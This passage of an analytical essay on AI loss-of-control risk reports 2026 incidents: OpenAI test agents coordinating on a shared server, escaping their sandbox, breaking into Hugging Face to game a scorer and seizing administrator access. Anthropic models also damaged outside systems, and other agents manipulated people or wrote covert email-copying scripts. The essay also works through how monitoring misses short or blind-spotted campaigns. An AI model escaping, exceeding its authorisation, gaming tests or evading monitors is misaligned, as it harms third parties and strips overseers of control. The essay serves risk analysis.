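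METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company had made it a high priority to shut it down. Both limits depend on the company already looking. METR didn't say that anyone would quickly notice a small deployment that nobody suspected.

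METR admits several limits. Any company could leave the project without public notice until it approved its private information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The companies could also redact private information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its dependence on good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

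These limits make it more likely that METR left out bad news than good news. Its finding that agents could start small rogue deployments is therefore more secure than its finding that they couldn't make them robust. But unlike with some of METR's earlier evaluations, the companies had no right to approve the report, and METR stands by its conclusions. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the finding about robustness applies to the models of early 2026 but perhaps not to those of that autumn. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

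### How Anthropic rates the risk

In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, lists sabotage first among the threats from autonomous AI. Anthropic again rated the risk very low but not negligible for Opus 4.6, released that month.

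METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with the rating, but found weaknesses in the reasoning. METR worried that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. These problems matter most where Anthropic considers monitoring weak. For sabotage of government decisions, for example, Anthropic relies largely on evidence, partly from those tests, that the model has no motive.

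In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. It thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but considered it more dangerous because it was more capable. Several reassurances had also weakened. Anthropic downgraded the model's lack of motive from moderate to weak reassurance against a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, although it saw no sign that the model would use such a deployment to do harm. It also downgraded monitoring from moderate to weak reassurance against self-exfiltration.

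The wording of the rating then changed twice. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of Claude Mythos 5's system card, a document describing the model and its tests, from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. By August the risk had actually risen to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models' capabilities.

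The ratings are hard to use in a calculation because Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them. "Very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Anthropic also rated Opus 4.6 for the risk of catastrophic outcomes but Mythos Preview for the risk of "significantly harmful" ones, which presumably include smaller disasters. The upward trend is still informative, since a company has little commercial reason to announce that its products have become riskier. But the ratings combine every route to harm, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the risk of sabotage and how much from the risk of escape.

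### Would somebody notice in time?

The main argument that a catastrophe is unlikely without an escape starts from Shlegeris's point that an AI not far more capable than people would need to take a great many actions to cause one. Somebody could notice any of those actions while the developer's safety measures are running. He therefore thinks a rogue deployment, which gets rid of the safety measures first, is the more likely route.

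Suppose that people have a 2% chance of noticing each harmful action, and that the chances are independent. The probability that nobody notices any of *n* actions is

0.98ⁿ

If each action independently has a 2% chance of being detected, the chance that 200 actions all go undetected is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Even quite poor monitoring should therefore catch a long campaign. One discovery may be enough, because it gives people a reason to search for the rest. Anthropic applies this argument to targeted sabotage of its safety research, where it thinks most of the damage could be reversed if somebody found it reasonably quickly.

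By the same formula, a short campaign of five actions has a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of going unnoticed. In Anthropic's table, the routes that need few actions are all highly complex, so a model has to be either very persistent or very skilful. That is reassuring about a model with modest skills, but less so as models improve, because a more capable model can manage with fewer steps.

The chances may not be independent, either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitoring has a blind spot covering everything this AI does. The probability that nobody notices 200 actions is then

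0.1 + 0.9 × 0.018 ≈ 0.12

This is over six times as high as before, and it can't fall below 10% no matter how many actions the AI takes. Shlegeris accepts that a catastrophe could happen this way. His example is a slow bias in a widely used AI companion, where each conversation looks harmless and only the total effect on public opinion does damage.

Monitoring can also be absent. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report, lists the lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Shlegeris raises a different concern, that strict privacy promises to customers could stop a company from connecting many small warning signs. In both cases an AI could take many actions without anyone having a real chance to notice.

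People also have to notice the problem soon enough. Much of Anthropic's monitoring reviews what a model has already done, which Anthropic acknowledges is unsuitable where the harm can't be undone. Discovering bias after a week is soon enough for a company to repeat a study, but too late for a government that has already started a war on biased advice.

The exception Shlegeris finds most compelling is an AI that corrupts its successor in a few actions, for instance through its training data. He doesn't know of a good case for any other catastrophe that an ordinary AI could cause in so few steps. But Anthropic doubts that a few actions would be enough even for this. It thinks Opus 4.6 would have needed more corrupted data than it could produce in one session, and that the effect would have had to compete with everything else the successor learned. The successor would also have had to pass its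 own safety tests. In April, though, Anthropic downgraded its two main reassurances about this route, the model's lack of motive and the checks on training data.

A corrupted successor would also have to carry out the catastrophe, and that would presumably take many actions of its own. So the argument seems to apply again, one model later. The difficulty is that it treats the chance of noticing as fixed, while sabotaged safety research could lower it. Suppose an AI takes five actions that make its dangerous successor look safe, and people therefore watch the successor less closely, so that their chance of noticing each of its actions falls from 2% to 0.1%. The successor then takes 200 actions. The probability that nobody notices anything at either stage is

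0.98⁵ × 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74

With the original monitoring, the successor's 200 actions would have had less than a 2% chance of going unnoticed.

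## In the incidents of 2026, which came first, the escape or the harm?

In the largest known case of 2026, AI agents got from a sandbox at OpenAI onto the internet about three days before they broke into another company, Hugging Face. In four smaller cases at Anthropic, a mistake had already left the models connected to the internet, so they didn't need to break out. People outside both companies suffered damage, although no model is known to have copied its weights.

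### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to download. In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a very persistent research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve some hidden text, called a flag. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages.

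Agents had been misusing that server since the spring. In May, during training, they began leaving each other notes on it, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. The trouble on 13 May began without an escape. OpenAI had given one agent internet access for its work, and when the agent couldn't find a file, it searched Hugging Face with somebody else's access token, which was already exposed online.

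Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. An OpenAI team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, agents overloaded the package server until it crashed, so OpenAI suffered the first damage. After finding that agents had made themselves administrators, staff rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July. But the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board.

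Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. About 32 hours later, they were running commands on a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them with the others. Early on 11 July, a little over three days after reaching the internet, agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's own servers. They started running commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

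In all, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials for the company's internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never went live. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company found no sign that agents had altered any public models or datasets. If they had, the harm could have spread to everyone who downloaded the altered files.

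### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced three days later that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also contacted law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

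OpenAI's own alert came at about noon UTC on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended. A new attack, this time on OpenAI's research systems, triggered the alert. Some of the agents involved ran on a different unreleased model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to become administrators again. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of the machine running the package server.

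On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day. By 23 July it had stopped all use of the research model and closely related models, except for one little-used version that staff found and shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any point, because they were running on its own servers, but an off switch limits harm only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it. The alert came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet, and the victim knew about the problem before OpenAI did.

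OpenAI says its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on the next one.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study about 1,300 agent transcripts at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending each other over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. But of the 533 that had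 been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't give them the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

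Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first disclosure, in July, that the agents were looking for the test solutions. In both accounts, the agents left the sandbox and broke into another company to get a better score.

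The attack couldn't have helped the agents, because they could already have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway. One agent paused because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to and gave it six minutes. A few agents refused to take part.

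We know less about the agents' motives than about the timing. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. The investigators found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

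Luck may also have limited the damage. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the stop can't have been a response to it. Even so, the remaining agents were still downloading Hugging Face's source code almost a day later.

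### Did any weights leave OpenAI's servers?

If an agent had copied its weights to an outside machine, OpenAI could not have ended the incident by shutting down its own systems. After the July disclosure, critics demanded that OpenAI prove no agent had done this. They didn't think it was likely, but OpenAI had already failed to notice a break-out for days, and the critics didn't want "probably not" to become an acceptable answer. They wanted companies to provide the same proof after every escape.

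Others replied that there was no reason to suspect a copy. An agent normally depends on separate machines. One holds the weights and runs the model, another keeps track of the agent's work, and a third runs the programs the agent writes. The sandbox is on the third machine, so an agent that breaks out of the sandbox still has no access to the weights. Companies also guard the machine with the weights especially carefully.

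This is a good reason to think that copying was unlikely. But the argument describes how AI companies usually arrange their systems, and the people making it didn't know exactly how OpenAI had arranged its own. The agents also got well beyond a single sandbox. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster and could read many of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys.

In its August technical report, OpenAI says it locked down the research model's weights by 23 July. It later moved the saved versions of the model to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. These steps make a future theft harder, but the report doesn't establish whether an agent had already copied the weights.

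The list of what the agents took includes credentials, code and test data, but no model weights. However, OpenAI never says that it looked for signs that weights had been copied and found none. It does make that kind of statement about smaller matters, such as whether any of its systems had run a tampered file that agents had planted. The outside investigators couldn't settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the extent of the security breach.

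Checking the weights also wouldn't rule out every way an agent could keep running. An agent could copy its instructions and notes to an outside machine, then use stolen credentials to run the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could at least end that by deactivating the model, as it did with the research model. A copy of the weights would be worse, so the critics' demand is reasonable even if the answer is probably reassuring.

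### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, according to Hindustan Times. All four happened during security tests in which models were connected to the internet by mistake:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort and couldn't. It then got into an outside system and read a user's personal information.
- Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
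- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

In these cases the boundary had failed before the model did anything. Opus 4.7 seems to have been following its instructions, but against a real company. Someone who thinks escape is the worst case could still call this an escape, since the model acted outside the area its operators had intended. On that definition, an AI can escape without trying to, and a developer could cause an escape by configuring a test badly.

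Harm can also continue after an agent has stopped. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5, but that wouldn't remove the software package from other people's computers.

### Manipulation, and an email script that never ran

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had used social engineering, which means manipulating people to get information or access. Hindustan Times reports that the institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 is more manipulative, since it may have had more runs or different tasks. A stronger sandbox is only a partial defence against social engineering, because the AI can ask a person to do what the sandbox blocks.

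On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them and sent no email. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. If the agent had already had access to the email system, it could have leaked private messages without escaping.

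There were many smaller incidents. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. With about 340 incidents in those 30 days, most must have been minor. Some of the increase may reflect greater attention to the subject, because the period includes OpenAI's July disclosure.

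### Did OpenAI lose control?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, said in November that we are already seeing "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times. He said that agents had broken into Hugging Face, then come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI, and that similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

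Russell describes the damage to OpenAI in stronger terms than the company does. OpenAI says that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster but didn't affect the company's products or customer data. Still, if agents can make themselves administrators of a company's systems and create new accounts there, the company has clearly lost control of something important.

Whether the incident counts as "loss of control" depends on the definition. It fits the EU Code's wording, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents. It also fits a United Nations scientific panel's definition, reported by Hindustan Times, which covers cases where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for at least 11 days. But it doesn't meet the stricter definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, because regaining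 control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, which leaves open whether this was one. Russell's wording is fair under the broader definitions, but readers who have the stricter one in mind will think something much worse happened.

### How severe were the incidents?

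| Case | Boundary crossed | Who was harmed | When it came to light | Was control regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Sandbox and company network | Hugging Face and users of other services | Hugging Face stopped it by 13 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | Yes, by 29 July |
| OpenAI's agents in its research cluster | Sandbox | OpenAI | 19 July | Yes, after OpenAI rebuilt the cluster |
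| Anthropic's four tests | Intended limit on internet access, left open by mistake | Outside businesses and users | Disclosed July to September | No lasting loss reported, but other people's systems had installed the package |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Limits on permitted behaviour | No damage reported | August | No lasting loss reported |
| OpenAI's email scripts | None known | Nobody | Disclosed 18 November | The agent never ran the scripts |

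All of these incidents are probably deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, where bounded loss of control starts at $1.4 billion in losses. Nobody has published a total cost for the Hugging Face incident. If it was $50 million, for example, the incident would score about 52, ten points below the boundary. OpenAI's delays could add a lot to the total, since the company put its largest planned training run on hold. But the total would have to be 28 times as high to reach $1.4 billion.

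Most of the harm was also short-lived. The main exceptions were things agents left behind, such as Mythos 5's software package and the keys that other agents found on OpenAI's server six days later.

The incidents are bad evidence for the maximum claim if "escape" means leaving a sandbox, because OpenAI's agents did that and the companies involved recovered within weeks. If "escape" means copying weights to outside hardware, no known incident tests the claim. The incidents don't refute the limit claim, because none was a catastrophe. But they show that agents can seriously harm other companies while their weights, as far as anyone knows, stay where they are.

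More capable agents may be harder to survive. The agents in July tried for a better test score, got in each other's way, and left thousands of messages describing what they were doing. Agents with larger aims might do more damage, and more skilful ones might hide it better. There may also have been incidents that nobody has noticed.

There may be less time to respond as well. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, but it would be too slow for agents that could do it in ten minutes.

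## Can AI do as much harm when no system disobeys anyone?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ignored their operators' limits. But an AI that does exactly what its user asks can also contribute to a disaster. The user may be malicious or mistaken, or millions of users may make individually harmless choices that add up to a disaster. If any of these disasters could reach the scale of a catastrophe, the limit claim is false.

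A catastrophe counts against the limit claim only if AI makes it much more likely or much worse, since people could fight a nuclear war without any AI. It doesn't have to cause extinction. A disaster that killed 100 million people, a little over 1% of humanity, would be severe enough.

### Engineered pandemics

Anyone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain or design a pathogen, produce it and release it without alerting the authorities. The fear is that AI will supply expertise that most would-be attackers lack. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), one request was for help with a research proposal on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that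 such research could also lead to better vaccines.

This case shows that people ask AI for dangerous help, but not that this person meant harm or that an answer would have made the difference. A developer's list of blocked requests leaves out requests its systems missed. The protection worked only because the user didn't get what they asked for, so when people try to misuse AI, a system that obeys everyone is more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses.

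AI wouldn't have to make any single attacker likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people try to start a pandemic over ten years, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If AI raises each attacker's chance to 1 in 1,000, this becomes

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

These numbers are invented, but they show why developers worry about small amounts of help that reach a great many people.

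Michael Vermeer, whose work on stopping a rogue AI was discussed earlier, led a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. His team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

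A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would isolate themselves, so an attacker who wanted extinction would also have to reach the survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

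The main doubt is whether attackers could do the practical work. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 in under six hours. But someone who has the design of a toxic molecule or a virus still has to make it and release it, and can fail at either step. This difficulty is a good reason to think an AI-assisted pandemic is less likely than the most alarming accounts suggest, but it doesn't limit how many people would die if an attack succeeded.

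### War and nuclear escalation

An obedient AI can help start a war by being wrong. In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had scrambled to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI-assisted intelligence report led it to believe that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI had made this up. According to the summary in *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), US aircraft were already in the air when human intelligence caught the error. CNN's reporter wrote that the report "almost started a war", though the account relies on unnamed sources. An ordinary mistake came close to having the same effect as the AI's deliberate errors in Redwood Research's example of a foolish war.

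Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists three broader routes to a catastrophic war. Advanced AI could raise the stakes of a conflict between great powers by speeding up weapons development and making the future look all-or-nothing. It could lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems could also cause an unintended escalation by miscalculating or by undermining nuclear deterrence.

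Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with existing nuclear weapons. He writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Edward Geist, also of RAND, told a panel covered by The Debrief that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

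This finding does little to support the limit claim, because Vermeer still expects such a war to be "cataclysmic". The study's finding about probability is more useful. CityNews reports that, according to the study, AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of strict safeguards in command systems. That could change if governments build AI into the chain of decisions, or if an AI gains unauthorised access.

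In 2025, other researchers at RAND studied ways AI could cause the next big war and concluded that none was likely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and people still oversee the important decisions. The episode with the Chinese ship fits this view, since a person did catch the mistake. But the person caught it late, and this safeguard depends on having people who check the AI's reports and enough time to do it.

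### A coup with obedient soldiers

Someone who wants to overthrow a government by force normally needs soldiers, and soldiers may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. It describes three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody, most likely an executive at an AI company, builds AIs that appear to serve the government but follow that person's hidden instructions.
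- **Exclusive access.** A few people have far better AI than anyone else for designing weapons, hacking and planning.

A secretly loyal AI deceives the government that deploys it, so a defender of the ceiling view could call this a loss of control. Singular loyalty and exclusive access, by contrast, don't require disobedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival rushes to buy military robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. He may not need many, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

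The main doubt is whether anyone will have such AI. Forethought assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, and two of its three risk factors also require governments or armies to deploy them widely. It says all three depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025. It also thinks precautions could make the risk very low. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough of it for a coup. Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with coups, so safety would again require some disobedience.

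### Why such a tyranny could last

Dictators depend on other people, who can strike, desert or plot against them. Forethought argues that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace all these people, including the allies who helped with the coup. Strikes would achieve little if AIs did the work. AI could also monitor opponents and produce propaganda on a scale that no human secret police could manage.

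Suppose a dictatorship has a 5% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI reduces that yearly chance to 0.5%, its chance of lasting 50 years rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, and the average time until it falls rises from 20 years to 200.

A regime that lasted 200 years would have to survive its founder's death, and a ruler's death is one of the few dependable weaknesses of a dictatorship. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AIs to keep pursuing their goals far into the future. If their country also led the world in AI, they might gain effective control over everyone else, and then no foreign power could remove them.

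Nobody knows how low the yearly risk could go, and a regime that trusts its AIs completely also risks losing power to them. In a forum discussion, *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AIs to carry out the coup and can't easily use people to keep them in check. The coup would then help cause the loss of control.

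If the AIs stay loyal, though, this is not a loss of control in the usual sense, because someone can still direct them and shut them down. That power belongs to the person everyone else needs protection from.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe with no attacker. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so most production is by people and for people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Even a harmful ideology is limited by its need for living followers to spread it.

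If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human workers, companies and governments have less incentive to serve people. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Wages eventually fall, so people have less to spend. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what citizens want. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that would reverse the change. AI companions and AI-written news may also shape what people want.

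Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their influence disappears. Suppose people receive 60% of all income, and their income grows by 2% a year while all other income grows by 15%. After 30 years their income is 81% higher, but their share of the total has fallen to about 4%. In the absolute form, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

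Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners of obedient AIs could lose control. Competition would push owners to delegate more and more decisions, and AIs would act too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise them closely. An owner could still order a company's AIs to slow down, but the company would then lose to its rivals. If the owners did stay in charge, a small class of them could hold nearly all the power, which would be closer to Forethought's tyranny.

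Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would decline so smoothly. He argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as political movements, conflict and changes in how people see AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who resist.

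Some recent evidence favours Jedlička. A Blue Rose Research poll from September 2026 found that 80% of respondents expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites the poll and notes that critics have questioned the firm's AI polling methods. People are clearly paying attention, but they may not be able to stop the process. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, timing matters, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. Jedlička himself thinks the worst disruption may come from the struggle over AI before the most advanced systems arrive.

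This scenario counts as loss of control under some definitions, even though no AI escapes. The Singapore Consensus includes cases where humans passively cede control. Chin classifies such scenarios as "gradual loss of control", which is unintentional and involves many AIs instead of one. The EU Code fits less well because its definition concerns whether humans can direct, modify or shut down "a model". People might be able to do that with every individual model but not with an economy that runs on millions of them.

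### Severity and persistence compared

| Outcome | Worst plausible result | How hard is it to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Most people die; extinction not ruled out | Nobody can switch off a pathogen, but outbreaks end and survivors can rebuild |
| Nuclear war | Cataclysm, though probably not extinction with existing arsenals | Governments can stop fighting, but some of the damage continues |
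| Tyranny with loyal AI | Atrocities and, at the extreme, rule over the whole world | Could last indefinitely, though the ruler could end it |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose their influence for good, and possibly their lives | No single person or company could reverse it |
| Escape of a model like those of 2026 | Crime and disruption | Copies may be very hard to eliminate |
| Escape of a hostile superintelligence | Extinction or worse | Probably impossible |

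Wars and pandemics are more severe than the escape of a weak model, but probably less persistent. A tyranny or gradual disempowerment could be nearly as persistent as the escape of a superintelligence. Only the hostile superintelligence clearly combines the greatest severity with the greatest persistence, and that follows from the table's assumption that it is both superior and hostile.

### Are human attackers less dangerous than an uncontrolled AI?

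Defenders of the ceiling view can accept most of this and reply that human attackers have limits. They need money and helpers, and they make mistakes. Governments can threaten to punish them. Most attackers also want to live, or want their country or cause to survive. An uncontrolled superintelligence might have none of these limits.

The RAND study gives this reply some support. Vermeer's team concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would need four things:

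- the aim of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

A future AI with robots could meet the last condition, but a human attacker hardly could, and anyone who wanted every human dead would also have to want their own death. The team found that extinction required intent in all three of its scenarios, the third of which was the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases to make the Earth uninhabitable.

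The Existential Risk Observatory thinks the RAND study overstates how hard it would be for AI to cause human extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that an AI in control of society could do this without one perfect weapon, for example by ordering one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides, or by giving a few people a false reason to build weapons. The AI would also have as long as it liked, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it.

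That is a strong argument about severity, but much of it applies to a human tyrant too. A ruler whose AIs have replaced every soldier and official also controls society and has plenty of time. The remaining difference is that a tyrant probably wants some people to stay alive.

The reply therefore supports the maximum claim much better than the limit claim. Wanting to survive stops people from trying to kill everybody, but it hasn't stopped them from starting wars that killed millions. A leader may expect to win, and an attacker who releases a pathogen may misjudge how far it will spread. Some attackers don't expect to live. AI also weakens the other limits by giving a small group the skills of a much larger one, and deterrence works badly if nobody can tell who is responsible.

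### The debate of September 2026

The argument over which danger is greater became very public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

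Several writers thought people were the greater danger. Franzen, a technology journalist, wrote that he worried less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to hurt each other. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value human beings, and that people could fight back with other AIs. The first reason is weak, because an AI can be very capable without caring about people. The second is better, but AIs that can fight a rogue system should also help against human attackers, so this reason doesn't show which danger is greater.

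The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that AI is already doing harm in war without disobeying anyone. It cites reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Israel's military used an AI tool called Lavender to produce kill lists in Gaza, and other automated systems to bomb people once they had gone home to their families. On this account, the systems worked as intended and the harm came from the orders. This is stronger evidence about how likely such harm is than any forecast, because the harm has happened. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, since wars have killed large numbers of civilians without AI.

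The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) also argues that humans are the greater worry, but partly for a different reason. Its columnist argues that the rogue agents of 2026 were still under the control of people who had encouraged their behaviour and stopped paying attention. This is negligence rather than misuse. OpenAI's staff may deserve the blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody there requested it. The column also draws on the RAND study and takes its three threats to require human action. But the study requires an actor who intends extinction, and in Vermeer's own account that actor is an AI.

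### Disagreements about probability and severity

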